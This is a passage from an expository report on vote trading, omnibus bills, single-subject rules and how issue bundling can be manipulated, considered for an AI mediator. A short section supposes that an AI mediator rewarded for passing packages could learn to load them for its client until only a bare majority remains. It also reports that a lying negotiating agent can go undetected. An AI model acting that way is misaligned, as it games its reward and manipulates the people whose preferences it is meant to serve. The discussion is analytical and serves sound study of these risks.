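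*Logrolling in Congress* (Battaglini, Leone Sciabolazza and Patacchini, 2023) returns to school ties, this time using about 2.5 million individual votes in the House between 2005 and 2015. It counts two members as connected if they graduated from the same institution within four years of each other. The House often votes several times on one bill, so the paper compares the same member's votes on the same bill when different numbers of that member's connections were on one side. This rules out the explanation that former schoolmates just liked the same bills.

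Legislators tended to follow the majority of their connections, but party leaders had about seven times as much influence on a "yes" vote. School ties mattered most when neither the legislator nor the party leadership had much interest in the vote. Battaglini and colleagues report that school ties then had about 55 times as much influence as when both were interested.

Part of the 55-fold difference reflects how rarely members voted on the topic they cared about most. Only about 1% of votes concerned that topic, and the measure of influence gives a smaller number when a situation is rare. The direction of the result still fits the argument from intensity, because members gave away the votes that mattered least to them.

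Members at the centre of the trading network were no better than others at getting their own bills through Congress, but they were more likely to be promoted to a party leadership post, an important committee or higher office. This was true of members who gave support as well as those who received it. Battaglini and colleagues suggest that trading shows loyalty. A trade can therefore help a politician's career without giving voters more of what they want.

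### Package deals in the European Union

Package deals are easier to find in the European Union, where the European Parliament and the Council of Ministers, which represents national governments, negotiate over many laws at once. *Legislative Package Deals in EU Decision-Making* (Kardasheva, 2009) covered 1,465 proposals in 19 policy areas and found that about a quarter of the laws completed between May 1999 and April 2007 depended on an informal package deal.

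Governments mainly used these deals to keep control of spending and pass laws quickly. In return, the Parliament gained influence over expensive policies and more institutional power. Packages were also more common when one side cared more about an issue than the other, according to LSE's *The state of EU law making now resembles a political Harlem shake*. This is some of the clearest evidence that real legislators trade for the reason Buchanan and Tullock gave.

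Negotiators can also trade within a single law. Aksoy (2012), in *Institutional Arrangements and Logrolling*, found that governments in EU negotiations changed position less often when a law needed unanimity than when it needed only a majority. But when a law that needed unanimity covered several issues, governments often gave way on one point and got a better result on another. Giving every party a veto, which would protect bloc C, need not end trading if there are enough issues to trade.

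Smaller packages seem easier to agree on. *Time is of the essence* examined 599 controversial EU laws from 1999 to 2009. Decisions tended to be faster when negotiators made trades within one proposal and slower when they packaged several proposals together. Negotiators may save these packages for their hardest disputes, though, so the packages did not necessarily cause the delay.

### Most of the measured trades concern money

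The deals Stratmann studied were about subsidies. Cohen and Malloy defined senators' interests by the industries in their states, and found that states received more discretionary spending when their senator had a schoolmate on a powerful committee. Kardasheva found that packages were more likely when a law distributed money.

None of these studies shows a legislator giving up a position on abortion to get a different result on the death penalty. The studies by Guerrero and Matter and by Battaglini and colleagues covered votes on every subject, so their data may include such trades, but they do not report trades over moral questions separately.

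Legislators probably trade fewer votes on moral questions such as abortion. A legislator can defend a vote for another state's bridge as ordinary politics, while an unexpected vote on abortion would attract attention and might end a career. These studies also suggest that trades depend on legislators who don't care much about an issue, and few are indifferent to abortion. The best evidence on moral questions comes from legislative packages that contain them.

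### Omnibus bills and the rules against them

An omnibus bill combines measures from many areas of policy. In *Hitching a Ride* (2001), the political scientist Glen Krutz explains that the bill has a core that most members want or feel they must pass, such as the annual budget. Leaders attach measures that might fail alone, and members who dislike an attachment have to decide whether to vote against the core as well. Krutz argues that leaders use these bills to get past deadlock in Congress and the threat of a presidential veto.

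The US budget now depends heavily on bundled bills. Congress is supposed to pass 12 separate spending bills each year. Between fiscal years 1977 and 2026, it finished all its regular spending bills on time in only four years, and it has often combined late ones. In December 2020, it put all 12 into one 5,593-page bill, which members had a few hours to read. The bill also included pandemic relief, two new museums and a statement of US policy on who may choose the next Dalai Lama.

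Most American states forbid combining unrelated provisions in one bill, at least on paper. *Chaos, Direct Democracy, and the Single Subject Rule* (Cooter and Gilbert, 2006) traces the idea to a Roman law of 98 BC. By the end of the twentieth century, 43 states had some version of the rule for their legislatures. Nebraska's constitution, for example, states that "No bill shall contain more than one subject". Courts generally agree that the rule's main purpose is to prevent logrolling.

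The problem is deciding what counts as one subject. A court can treat "transport" as a single subject or divide it into roads, railways and ports. Cooter and Gilbert found that judges usually read "subject" so broadly that the rule has little effect. They propose that courts look at voters' preferences instead of the topic, and remove any provision that would have failed in a separate vote.

Cooter and Gilbert think this matters more for ballot measures than for legislatures. Legislators can amend a bill or reject it and expect a revised version, but voters in a referendum must accept or reject the text they get. A policy assistant could run Cooter and Gilbert's test with a survey, which judges can't easily do.

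Strict enforcement carries the risk that judges will favor measures they agree with. In *Aggressive Enforcement of the Single Subject Rule* (2010), John Matsusaka and Richard Hasen studied appeal court decisions on ballot measures in five states. In states that enforced the rule strictly, judges were about twice as likely to uphold a measure when their party background suggested they would agree with it. Party mattered much less in states with looser enforcement. A mediator that decides which issues belong together would also be tempted to favor the outcomes it prefers, or would at least be suspected of doing so.

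There is little direct evidence on whether these rules lead to better laws. States that adopted them differ in many other ways, and weak enforcement makes it hard to know what a state without the rule would do differently.

### The Compromise of 1850

In 1850, Congress was deadlocked over slavery in land the United States had taken from Mexico. Senator Henry Clay wanted to settle several disputes together. His main bill would have admitted California as a free state, set up governments for New Mexico and Utah without banning slavery there, and settled the border of Texas. Clay also supported separate measures to help slaveholders recapture people who had escaped and to end the slave trade in Washington, DC.

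Clay hoped that each side would accept the parts of the bill it disliked to get the parts it wanted. Instead, opponents of different parts united against the bill. On 31 July, the Senate removed one section after another until only the plan for Utah was left.

Senator Stephen Douglas then brought the measures forward separately, and all had passed by September. Northern senators supplied most of the votes for admitting California, which passed 34–18. Southern senators supplied most of the votes for the Fugitive Slave Act, which passed 27–12, with about a third of the Senate not voting. A small group of moderates supported both sides' measures and gave each one its majority.

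This can happen with three blocs. Suppose a northern bloc gains 2 from admitting California and loses 3 from a measure the South wants, a southern bloc has those payoffs swapped, and a moderate bloc gains 1 from each.

| Bloc | California | Southern measure | Both together |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Northern | 2 | −3 | −1 |
| Southern | −3 | 2 | −1 |
| Moderate | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Each measure passes 2–1 if the blocs vote on it separately, but the package fails 2–1. This is the reverse of X and Y, which fail separately but pass as a package. Kadane gives a similar explanation for why voters rejected single packages of constitutional reform. When a package fails, a mediator should therefore check whether its parts have majorities of their own.

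The separate votes were still partly linked, however. Everyone knew the other measures were coming, and some members stayed away instead of voting against a law they disliked, which looks like an unspoken trade. The settlement most harmed Black Americans, including free people whom slave catchers could now seize without a jury trial, and none of them had a vote in Congress. The historian David Potter thought "armistice" was a better word than "compromise", since neither side had agreed to the other's terms.

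### The Hyde Amendment

The Hyde Amendment bars the US government from paying for most abortions, mainly through Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. Congress first attached it to a spending bill in 1976 and has renewed it with the budget ever since, because it is not a permanent law.

Part of the dispute over federal funding for abortion was divisible. Congress has changed the exceptions to the funding ban several times, and since 1993 they have covered rape, incest and danger to the woman's life. But whether the government should pay for abortion in general has remained a yes-or-no question.

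In July 2021, House Democrats passed a health spending bill without the amendment. They needed Republican votes in the Senate, so the final package of March 2022 restored it. Democrats supplied most of the House votes for the part of the package that contained it. Many of them had voted to drop it the previous summer, but they also wanted the money for schools, hospitals and medical research.

The final vote alone does not show what the House thought about paying for abortions. An AI system that learned legislators' preferences only from final votes would wrongly conclude that these Democrats supported the amendment. It would need the earlier vote, or their own statements, to correct the error.

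The women who lost coverage did not choose this trade, and they did not necessarily benefit from the spending that Democrats got in return. That weakens the argument supporters of the package could make, that the trade was fair because Democrats valued the spending more. The threat of a government shutdown also makes a deal very hard to refuse, so the votes do not show that Democrats would have accepted this one under less pressure.

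### The ban on state AI laws

In 2025, Republicans in Congress put many of President Trump's plans on tax, immigration and energy into one budget bill. Before Congress wrote it, *Why Trump's 'One Big Beautiful Bill' Is Bad for Democracy* (Jones and Christakis, 2025) warned that such a package could push members to accept policies they would reject in separate votes.

The House version included a clause barring states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Supporters said 50 sets of rules would slow American companies. Opponents, including many Republican state officials, objected to removing state protections before Congress had passed any national ones. The House approved the whole bill on 22 May by 215 votes to 214.

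Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican who cast a pivotal vote for the bill, later said she had not known about its AI clause and would have voted no if she had.

Senators tried to find a middle option. They linked the ban to federal broadband money, and two Republicans negotiated a five-year version, but that agreement collapsed. On 1 July, the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the ban from the bill and then passed the rest.

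The 99–1 vote overstates opposition to the clause. By then the clause was certain to lose, and even Ted Cruz, its leading supporter in the Senate, voted to remove it. But the separate vote did let senators reject the clause without losing the tax cuts, a choice House members had not had.

### How voters judge a package

These cases involve professional politicians. Researchers have also used survey experiments to find out how ordinary voters respond when someone combines issues.

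*All or Nothing* (2026) tested three real ballot measures from the 2022 US elections, each with several provisions. The researchers varied how they asked people for their views and then compared support for the provisions with support for the whole measure. Voters showed a negativity bias, giving more weight to a provision they disliked than to one they liked. The bias was strongest on the most complex and least partisan of the three measures.

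A mediator who asks about each part and adds up the answers will therefore tend to overestimate support for a package. Giving losses extra weight isn't always bad for the group. Suppose that A and B counted every loss double when they considered passing X and Y together. Each would accept the package only if *h*, the value of its favourite issue, was above 2, which in that example is exactly when the package raises the group's total. The bias would block only the harmful trades, although the match would be less exact with other numbers.

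Bundling can also hide what people think about moral questions. Rodden and Gallego (2013), in *Issue-bundling*, asked 1,611 Americans to choose between invented candidates who took positions on economic issues (taxes and social spending) and moral issues (abortion and same-sex marriage). Some people chose between two candidates, one left-wing on both kinds of issue and the other right-wing on both. Others chose among four candidates who covered every combination.

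People's votes matched their opinions more closely when they had four candidates instead of two, and the improvement was much greater for moral issues than for economic ones. With only two candidates, people who agreed with one on moral issues and the other on economic issues tended to set their moral views aside. Religious voters were less willing to do this than secular voters, so bundling helped candidates on the economic right.

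In surveys from 1992 to 2004 that Rodden and Gallego discuss, about 40% of Americans were left of the sample's middle on one set of issues and right of it on the other. A package that looks balanced to a mediator may win because these people have given up on the part of their views they had no way to vote for.

*Disagreement Spillovers* (Bonomi, 2024), which reports experiments with about 6,500 Americans, suggests that moral issues can also reduce support for whatever accompanies them. In the main experiment, people read part of a political speech for or against joining the CPTPP, a trade agreement among Pacific countries. Some read a version that also took a position on abortion.

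When the speech favoured the trade agreement, people who disagreed with the speech's position on abortion were 13 percentage points less likely to support the agreement than people who read only the part about trade. They were also less likely to support it than people who read nothing. When the speech opposed the agreement, adding an abortion position that people disagreed with made them over 20 points more likely to support the agreement.

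Bonomi, in *Experimental Design for Recommendation Bundling*, also planned in advance to test for the opposite effect, in which people who agreed with the speaker about abortion would become more favourable to the speaker's view on trade. This effect did not appear, so adding the moral issue only lost support, among people who disagreed with the speaker about it.

A second pair of issues gave a similar result. People who supported letting transgender people adopt children were eight points less likely to back a tax reform when the speaker also wanted to ban such adoptions. But adding an economic proposal left people's moral views about the same.

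The experiments suggest that a mediator can't assume, as the three-bloc example does, that people will view Y the same way once someone attaches it to X. They don't show that voters would reject a good exchange, because the participants gave their opinion of the economic policy alone, and nobody offered them a win on one issue in return for a loss on another.

The effect disappeared when people read both messages but learned that they came from different sources. A mediator may therefore do better by making clear which group asked for each part of a package than by presenting the package as its own idea.

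### Minorities that win without a trade

Voters with strong feelings don't always need a deal. *The Tyranny of the Single-Minded* (2021), by the economists Laurent Bouton, Paola Conconi, Francisco Pino and Maurizio Zanardi, examines how US senators vote on guns, the environment and abortion. Senators serve six-year terms, and about a third of the seats are up for election every two years, so the economists could compare senators facing election soon with colleagues whose elections were years away.

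As their elections approached, Democratic senators became more likely to vote against gun control, and Republican senators became more likely to vote for environmental protection. Both groups moved towards a minority of voters who might choose a candidate on that issue alone. Retiring senators did not shift. The effect appeared only in states where that minority was neither very small nor very large.

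Nothing similar happened on abortion. The paper's explanation is that both sides have determined single-issue voters, so a senator who moves towards one group angers the other.

Gun control and the environment therefore resemble the lopsided cases where vote trading works best in theory, but abortion does not. A mediator could distinguish the two kinds of issue by asking people on each side whether that issue alone would change their vote.

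### From legislators to an AI mediator

Legislators trade votes under conditions that most people in a mediated dispute do not share. They meet repeatedly, and in Guerrero and Matter's data the two halves of an apparent trade were more than four years apart on average, whereas a citizens' assembly may last a few weekends. Members of Congress can also check how a trading partner voted, which voters in a referendum cannot do because the ballot is secret. An AI mediator that works with the public would therefore have to rely more on packages of issues, or on some formal guarantee that each side will keep its promise.

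Party discipline is another difference. Parties helped to organise the trades that Stratmann studied, and party leaders had far more influence on votes than old friends did. Party leaders often let members vote freely on moral questions, as they did on assisted dying in Britain, so trades on these issues should be harder to arrange even inside a legislature.

The evidence about packages is more useful to an AI system because it does not depend on long relationships. A policy assistant can read a bill of 5,593 pages and list the clauses barely related to the rest, which would have helped Greene. Before a vote, it can ask legislators or citizens about each clause as well as the whole bill. If a clause has support only as part of the package, the assistant can tell them and let them decide whether to keep it. The answers would also show whether dividing the bill would save it, as happened in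 1850, or defeat a deal that most people prefer.

An AI mediator should be more cautious about copying the vote trades themselves. Voters can, in principle, hold legislators accountable for their deals at the next election, but the studies provide clearer evidence that trading advances legislators' careers than that it serves their constituents. None of the studies measures what people outside the deals lost.

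## How the parties and the package-maker can manipulate the result

To arrange trades, a mediator has to ask people how much they care about each issue. Once people know how the mediator will use their answers, some can do better by lying. A mediator who knows everyone's preferences can also do harm by designing packages that defeat those preferences.

### Exaggerating how much you care

Suppose a mediator asks blocs A, B and C what they would gain or lose from X and Y, adds up the answers and passes any issue with a positive total. If everyone is honest, each issue has a total of 5 − 1 − 1 = 3, so both pass and C loses 2. C can block both issues by reporting a loss above 4 on each. For example, if C reports 4.5, each total falls to −0.5.

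A and B also have a reason to lie. B gets 4 if both issues pass but 5 if only Y passes, so B wants X to fail. B can make it fail by reporting a loss of 5 instead of 1, which brings the total to 5 − 5 − 1 = −1. A can do the same to Y. If both lie, both issues fail, and A and B each lose the 4 they would have gotten, even if C reports honestly.

A could respond by claiming that X is worth 50, and C by claiming a loss of 500. A limit on the numbers stops this escalation, but people will still exaggerate up to the limit. If the limit is 10 in either direction and everyone reports the maximum, X and Y each total 10 − 10 − 10 = −10. The mediator is then only counting how many people are for and against each issue, so the result is the same as with separate majority votes.

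### Why linked issues invite lies

Dietrich and List prove a more general result. They call a rule manipulable if someone who disagrees with the group's result on an issue can move it towards their own view by misreporting what they think, either about that issue or about another one. They consider rules that accept any consistent set of answers. If nobody can ever manipulate such a rule, it must have two properties:

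- The result on each issue depends only on what people say about that issue.
- The result on an issue stays the same if one more person adopts it as their own view.

The first property is simple to explain for yes-or-no issues. Suppose the result on X can change when some people change their answers on Y, while everyone's answer on X stays the same. If those people change their answers one at a time, at some point a single person's change reverses the result on X. If that person's honest answer on Y produces the result they dislike on X, they gain by giving the other answer.

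The mediator who added up the blocs' numbers treated X and Y separately, but the method lacks the second property. Dietrich and List illustrate the problem with averages. If half of a group says 10 and the other half says 20, the average is 15. When someone who said 10 switches to 15, the average rises, even though that person now agrees with the old result. Medians have both properties. The median of the blocs' numbers for X is −1, and C cannot change it by reporting −500. But the median also ignores how much A cares, so X fails as it would in an ordinary vote.

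Any method that links issues lacks the first property. If a mediator chooses packages based on people's reported preferences, or gives extra weight to people who lost earlier votes, answers about Y can affect the result on X. Someone can then sometimes gain on an issue by lying. Separate majority votes avoid this problem when the issues are logically independent, as X and Y are.

Even voting on each issue separately doesn't prevent manipulation when three or more issues depend on each other. Dietrich and List prove that, in such cases, no rule can be immune to manipulation if it also accepts all consistent answers, always gives consistent results, treats everyone equally and doesn't favour either side when a group splits between two views.

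Their three climate experts, whose majority answers contradicted each other, show why. To avoid the contradiction, the group could vote only on whether greenhouse gases will exceed a certain level and whether exceeding it would melt the Arctic ice, then deduce whether the ice will melt. It would conclude that the ice will melt, which two of the experts don't believe. One of them doubts that gases will reach the level but accepts that exceeding it would melt the ice. If he falsely denied this second claim, the majority would reject it and the group would conclude, as he believes, that the ice won't melt.

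The theorem is a limited guide to bargaining because it covers people's judgments on each issue but not how much they care about one issue compared with another. Someone who can improve the result on X only by making the result on Y worse may decide not to. Dietrich and List also point out that people may not know enough about others' views to manipulate the result, or may prefer to be truthful. A mediator who links issues therefore can't eliminate manipulation but may be able to make it less attractive.

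### Decoy issues

People can also lie about one issue to gain something on another. Two negotiators sometimes want the same result on an issue without realising it. If one notices first, they can pretend to oppose that result and then "give way" in return for a real concession. In politics, a party that privately supports a new hospital could threaten to vote it down, then offer to support it in return for votes on another bill.

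*A nasty but effective negotiation strategy* (O'Connor and Carnevale, 1997) found that people misrepresented what they wanted in 28% of simulated negotiations. Some lied outright, while others kept quiet when the other side offered something they already wanted. The tactic worked well for those who used it. It was more common among negotiators who cared mainly about their own outcome, and less common when both sides had recognised their shared interests.

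Software can learn a related trick. *The Misrepresentation Game* (Gratch, Nazari and Johnson, 2016) gives the example of a man and a woman dividing three apples and three oranges. The man values every piece of fruit at $5. The woman values each apple at $10 and has no use for oranges. If both are honest, a fair split gives her two apples and him everything else, so each gets what they consider $20 worth of fruit. But if she says she likes all fruit equally, a split of three apples for her and three oranges for him looks fair. She then gets $30 worth and he gets $15 worth, without knowing that he lost anything.

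The general method is to learn the other side's priorities and then claim to share them. People tend to believe this claim because they often assume the other side wants what they want. Gratch and colleagues compared this lie with honesty for all 14,400 combinations of two people's rankings of five issues. When the liar already knew the other side's ranking, lying never did worse than honesty, even when each issue was indivisible, although in that case it sometimes gained nothing.

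In a separate study, people were more satisfied with a deal from a lying agent than with the same deal from an honest one, so a mediator can't rely on satisfaction ratings to detect cheating.

Hale and Gratch's mediators could see both sides' priorities, and Yang and Nyarko's AI interviewed people only after they had a deal. Neither study tested whether an AI can find good trades when people have a reason to mislead it from the start.

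Another risk is that AI negotiators may misrepresent the people they work for without anyone intending it, as the models in *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining* could when they voted.

A mediator can make decoys riskier by privately asking everyone what they want on each issue and, before trading starts, settling any issue on which they all agree. Someone could still lie, but they would have to do so before knowing what the others want, and they might lose a result they would have got without trading for it.

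### Hiding support for a sure winner

Rules that share out wins among voters also tempt them to misreport their preferences. *Free-Riding in Multi-Issue Decisions* (Lackner, Maly and Nardi, 2023) studies voters who pretend to oppose something that will pass anyway. The rule then counts them as having lost on that issue and gives them more influence over other issues.

Suppose four people vote on two bills, and ties go to the opponents. A person's vote counts as 1 if they have not yet won anything and as 1/2 after one win. Everyone supports the first bill, so it passes and every vote now counts as 1/2. Two people support the second bill and two oppose it, so each side totals 1 and the bill fails.

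One supporter of the second bill could have voted against the first. The first bill would still have passed, by 3–1, but this person's vote would then have counted as 1 on the second bill, which would have passed by 1.5 to 1.

Lackner and colleagues examine two large families of rules, most of which give more weight to people who have won less. They prove that voters can sometimes gain by free-riding under all of these rules except the one that picks the most popular option on each issue. A policy assistant that keeps a record of wins should therefore expect people to try free-riding.

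Free-riding can also backfire. In one example with five voters and five issues, the rule favors whoever has won least at each step. A voter who votes honestly falls behind the others, becomes the only one in last place and wins the last two issues. If the same voter free-rides on the second issue, the rule favors them sooner, on the third issue. But they then share last place with two others whose wishes conflict with theirs, lose both remaining issues and finish with two wins instead of three.

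In simulations, Lackner and colleagues found that free-riding helped voters more often than it hurt them, but that the risk was significant. Free-riding never reduces the number of issues a voter wins under the rule that first maximizes the worst-off voter's wins, then the next worst-off voter's, and so on.

Voters may also find it hard to work out whether free-riding will benefit them. When a rule considers all the issues together, even deciding whether someone can free-ride on a given issue is NP-hard, so it may be very slow to compute. When a rule takes issues one at a time, voters can easily check whether a bill would pass without their vote, but they can't easily predict the effect on later issues. Lackner and colleagues accept that modern software solves many such problems, but they argue that free-riding appeals to people mainly because it is simple, so a calculation this difficult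 removes much of the attraction. That argument is weaker if each voter has an AI assistant to do the calculation.

Even a good assistant needs to know how other people will vote. *It's Not All Black and White* (Hartman, Segal-Halevi and Tao, 2025) measures how well a method resists cautious liars by counting how many other people's reports someone must know before they can tell a lie that might help them and cannot hurt them.

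In an auction where the winner pays their own bid, a bidder can safely bid slightly less than the item is worth to them without knowing any other bid. If the winner instead pays a mixture of their own bid and the second-highest one, a bidder has to know every other bid to do this safely. Hartman and colleagues don't study bargaining over several issues, but their approach suggests that a mediator should keep everyone's answers secret until the last person has replied.

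### Limiting claims of strong feeling

The main remedy for exaggeration is to limit how often each person can claim to care a lot. Jackson and Sonnenschein (2005) developed this idea in *Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions* after seeing Casella's work on storable votes.

They imagine two people choosing between two options. Each person favours one option either strongly (2) or weakly (1), and all four possibilities are equally likely. A mediator wants to follow whoever cares more and toss a coin if they care equally. With only one decision, both people will always claim to care strongly, so the mediator has to toss a coin whenever they disagree. They disagree half the time, one of them cares more in half of those cases, and the coin toss goes against that person half the time. The mediator therefore chooses wrongly in one decision out of eight.

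Now suppose they face 100 decisions like this. Each person must report a strong preference for the first option 25 times, a weak preference for it 25 times, and the same for the second option. Exaggerating a preference now uses up a strong report that the person may need for a more important decision. If neither person can predict what the other will report on a particular decision, each does best by being as honest as the quota allows.

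The quota itself forces people to tell some lies. With four decisions, each person must report each of the four preferences exactly once, but the chance that their real preferences fit this pattern is only 24/256, or about 9%. As the number of decisions *K* grows, the share of forced lies shrinks at least in proportion to 1/√*K*, so halving it may take four times as many decisions. Jackson and Sonnenschein prove that the results approach those the mediator would choose if everyone were honest. *Comment on Jackson and Sonnenschein (2007)* (Ball, Jackson and Kattwinkel, 2022) corrected one of the paper's definitions, but the main theorem still holds.

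A quota requiring each bloc to report a 5 on one issue and a 1 on the other would help with X and Y. A and B would no longer want to sabotage each other, because B could attack X only by giving up its strong claim for Y. C could still exaggerate, but on only one issue. If it reports a loss of 5 on X, X fails and Y passes.

To stop C from exaggerating at all, the mediator would have to know that C never cares strongly about these issues and set C's quota at zero. Knowing this is the main practical difficulty. Jackson and Sonnenschein assume that the mediator knows how often each person feels strongly, though not when, and that the decisions are many independent versions of the same problem. A long series of similar planning applications might come close to that, but abortion, assisted dying and the death penalty don't, and a country may vote on each only once in a generation.

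The method also assumes that different people's preferences are independent. To stop groups of three or more from coordinating their lies, it checks whether their reports look independent and replaces suspicious ones with random reports. Members of a political party often honestly agree, so this check could penalize them for having similar views.

The method lets people withdraw from the whole arrangement after seeing the results, but not from single decisions. If they could withdraw from one decision at a time, some could gain by lying and then withdrawing from the decisions that went badly. A mediator that uses quotas should therefore ask which issues people consider sacred before it collects their other answers.

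### Slicing and bundling

Whoever designs the packages can manipulate the result even when everyone answers honestly. Casella and Macé point out that an agenda-setter can attach something everyone dislikes to a popular package. A and B each gain 4 if X and Y pass together. A package-maker could add a measure that leaves every bloc 3 worse off, and A and B would still vote for the package because each comes out 1 ahead. C's loss would grow from 2 to 5, and the group's total would fall from 6 to −3. A and B would not have included the extra measure in a vote trade, since neither wants it.

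Câmara and Eguia (2017), in *Slicing and Bundling*, show that an agenda-setter can do even more by cutting policies into pieces. In their example, a proposer who has no vote wants to pass three policies. Each voter likes one of them and dislikes the other two:

| Voter | Education | Gun control | Taxes | All three |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 3 | −2 | −2 | −1 |
| 2 | −2 | 3 | −2 | −1 |
| 3 | −2 | −2 | 3 | −1 |

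Each policy fails 2–1 in a separate vote, and all three voters would reject a package of all three. The proposer can pass two policies by bundling them, because two voters then gain 1 each. The remaining policy still fails, because there is no popular policy left to bundle it with.

The proposer therefore cuts each policy in half and combines the halves into three bills:

| Bill | Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Voter 3 | Result |
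|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| Half of education, half of gun control | 0.5 | 0.5 | −2 | Passes 2–1 |
| Half of education, half of taxes | 0.5 | −2 | 0.5 | Passes 2–1 |
| Half of gun control, half of taxes | −2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | Passes 2–1 |
| Total | −1 | −1 | −1 | |

All three policies pass in full, and every voter ends up worse off than if nothing had passed. The voters understand what is happening, but rejecting a bill would leave two of them worse off by 0.5 each, so a promise to reject all three would be hard to keep. Câmara and Eguia prove that when a proposer with this power uses it as fully as possible under majority rule, a majority of voters never gains overall. If they did gain, the proposer could add more of what they don't want.

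If a policy can't be divided, the proposer in this example would have to settle for two policies out of three. But many yes-or-no issues can be divided by place or over time. A mediator who finds ways to divide an issue also creates pieces that a hostile package-maker could use.

Câmara and Eguia discuss requiring unanimity and allowing only one bill as remedies. They prove that both leave every voter at least as well off when all voters rank the policies in the same order. The voters in this example have different rankings, and only unanimity helps all of them. Each policy reduces the group's total payoff by 1, so any bill would leave somebody worse off and would fail under unanimity.

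If limited to one bill, the proposer could combine all of education and gun control with half of taxes. Voters 1 and 2 would break even, and Câmara and Eguia assume that voters who break even vote yes. Voter 3 would lose 2.5, compared with 1 under the three bills.

### Hostile packages built from real opinions

These examples use carefully chosen numbers. *It Is Easy For Multi-Issue Bundles To Advance Anti-Democratic Agendas* (Jones, Chervenak and Christakis, 2023) examines whether ordinary disagreements are also vulnerable, using both random and hostile packages. It assumes that every issue matters equally to every voter and that people vote honestly.

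Random packages help slightly on average. On a scale where 1 means everyone gets their way on everything and −1 means nobody gets their way on anything, the calculated average score is about 0.03 for 31 evenly divided voters and 11 issues. Splitting a package at random into four parts roughly doubles the benefit.

Deliberately designed packages can be much worse. In one example, seven voters unanimously reject a package of nine issues, even though seven of the issues have majority support. Each of those seven has four supporters, but the support is spread so evenly that every voter likes only four of the nine issues. Political parties use the same technique when they draw electoral districts to waste their opponents' votes.

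Jones and colleagues then used the 2020 American National Election Studies survey to create 1,000 imaginary committees, each with 10 Democrats, 10 Republicans and 11 other people. Every committee got the same 11 political issues. A computer searched the possible groupings of the issues for the one that would defeat the majority most often.

In all 1,000 committees, a hostile agenda-setter could defeat the majority on most of the 11 issues, usually seven or eight. In the worst case, the majority lost on every issue except free trade agreements.

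The simulations probably make manipulation look somewhat easier than it would be in practice. Jones and colleagues dropped the four issues with the most agreement, which are harder to overturn. They also excluded anyone who was neutral on any of the 11 issues, which left only about a tenth of the original respondents. Real voters care more about some issues than others and might reject a package because of a single item. But the method worked on every committee, which suggests that a determined agenda-setter wouldn't need unusual luck to succeed.

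Splitting a package doesn't necessarily protect voters. In another example, 13 voters consider 21 issues, split into one package of popular issues and another of unpopular ones. The popular package gets only two votes, and the unpopular one passes with three votes against. Someone who divides a package can therefore do as much damage as someone who chooses what goes into it.

### What a mediator's knowledge makes possible

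The agenda-setter in these simulations needs complete information about what everyone wants. Jones and colleagues note that congressional committee chairs already have some of this information about their members. An AI mediator that questions everyone privately could have almost all of it. A computer can also quickly check all 678,570 ways to group 11 issues, which is far too many for a person to compare by hand.

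The mediator also doesn't need a vote to manipulate the result. The agenda-setters studied by Câmara and Eguia, and by Jones and colleagues, have none, so it isn't very reassuring that an AI system only makes proposals and people decide. The AI doesn't have to be malicious either. If its developers reward it for getting packages passed, it may learn to add whatever its client wants until the package has only a bare majority.

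In *Propose or Vote*, Gersbach (2025) suggests making people choose between proposing and voting. When the options lie along a line, as tax rates do, and the number of people is odd, one stable result is that only the person in the middle makes a proposal. Their favourite option, which is the Condorcet winner, then takes effect. But X and Y have no Condorcet winner, and an AI mediator loses nothing by giving up a vote.

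Jones and colleagues recommend that once a group has collected everyone's preferences on every issue, it should use them to decide each issue separately. This would stop hostile packages, but it would also prevent every useful trade.

A less drastic safeguard is to publish the rule for choosing packages before the mediator collects any answers. Otherwise the mediator could pick the package it prefers and justify the choice afterwards. Once everyone has replied, the mediator could also publish the answers without names, so that anyone can check that the rule gives the same package. Waiting until then prevents people from using others' answers to plan a lie. In a small group, though, people may be able to guess who gave which answer.

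The group can also let any voter demand a separate vote on each part of a package. Unlike a single-subject law, this wouldn't require anyone to decide which measures belong together. It would defeat the sliced bills, because each half-policy would fail 2–1. Some good packages would stay whole. In Kadane's committee, nobody would gain by dividing the motion to scrap all three taxes, since separate votes would keep the taxes and cost everyone 40 cents.

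But C would certainly use this right against the deal between A and B, and the group would lose the deal's total gain of 6. A group that wants to allow such deals could require more than one objector. C could still block the deal alone if the threshold for forcing separate votes were a third of the voters, but not if it were 40%. The group should choose this threshold before anyone knows which issues will come up.

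## Do bargains across issues hold?

Suppose A and B agree to pass X and Y together, and C can't force separate votes. The deal can still fail if C tempts A or B away with a better offer, if further trades undo it, or if whichever bloc wins first breaks its promise. Casella and Macé complain that much of the early research mixed these problems up, so readers often can't tell whether people refused to trade because they expected others to undo the deal, or traded and then saw it undone.

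### Some other majority always has a better offer

Under the deal, A and B get 4 each and C gets −2. C can offer to vote for X if A votes against Y. Then only X passes, and A and C both gain, since A gets 5 and C gets −1. B now gets −1, so B proposes to C that they vote down X as well. That leaves everyone at 0, and A and B have a reason to revive their original deal.

C gains the defeat of Y from its offer to A, though the offer looks generous because C supports a law it opposes and gets no law in return. In *Generous legislators?*, Hortala-Vallve (2011) found the same behaviour in a model of three legislators who vote repeatedly. One legislator opposed both bills but supported the one they disliked less, which stopped the other two from passing both.

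Whenever a majority prefers a deal to the outcome of separate votes, another majority prefers something else to the deal. Peter Bernholz proved this in 1973 for two yes-or-no issues, and Miller's *Logrolling and The Arrow Paradox* gives a short proof for any number. The proof starts from Park and Kadane's result that only the issue-by-issue outcome can be a Condorcet winner. If a majority prefers a deal to that outcome, there is no Condorcet winner, so some other outcome must beat the deal. Conversely, if there is no Condorcet winner, some majority would gain by abandoning separate votes.

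The proof requires an odd number of voters with no ties in their preferences, separable preferences and simple majority rule. (C is indifferent between passing only X and passing only Y, but this doesn't break the cycle.) Changing either of the last two conditions can change the result. In the town that could afford only two of its three projects, preferences were not separable, and a deal to drop the tram might produce an outcome that no majority wanted to change. If every decision needed unanimous support, C would block the deal between A and B, and "neither passes" would last.

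Miller found it ironic that political scientists stressed the importance of logrolling while dismissing majority cycles as a mathematical curiosity. But the proof covers only what majorities prefer. Whether C can act on those preferences depends on whether the rules let anyone reopen the deal and who controls the votes at that point.

### Why trading can still stop

Casella and Palfrey (2018), in *Trading Votes for Votes. A Dynamic Theory*, treat votes as physical ballots that people can hand over. Any group can exchange ballots if the exchange would make everyone in it better off in a vote held immediately afterward. An allocation of ballots is stable when no group can make such an exchange.

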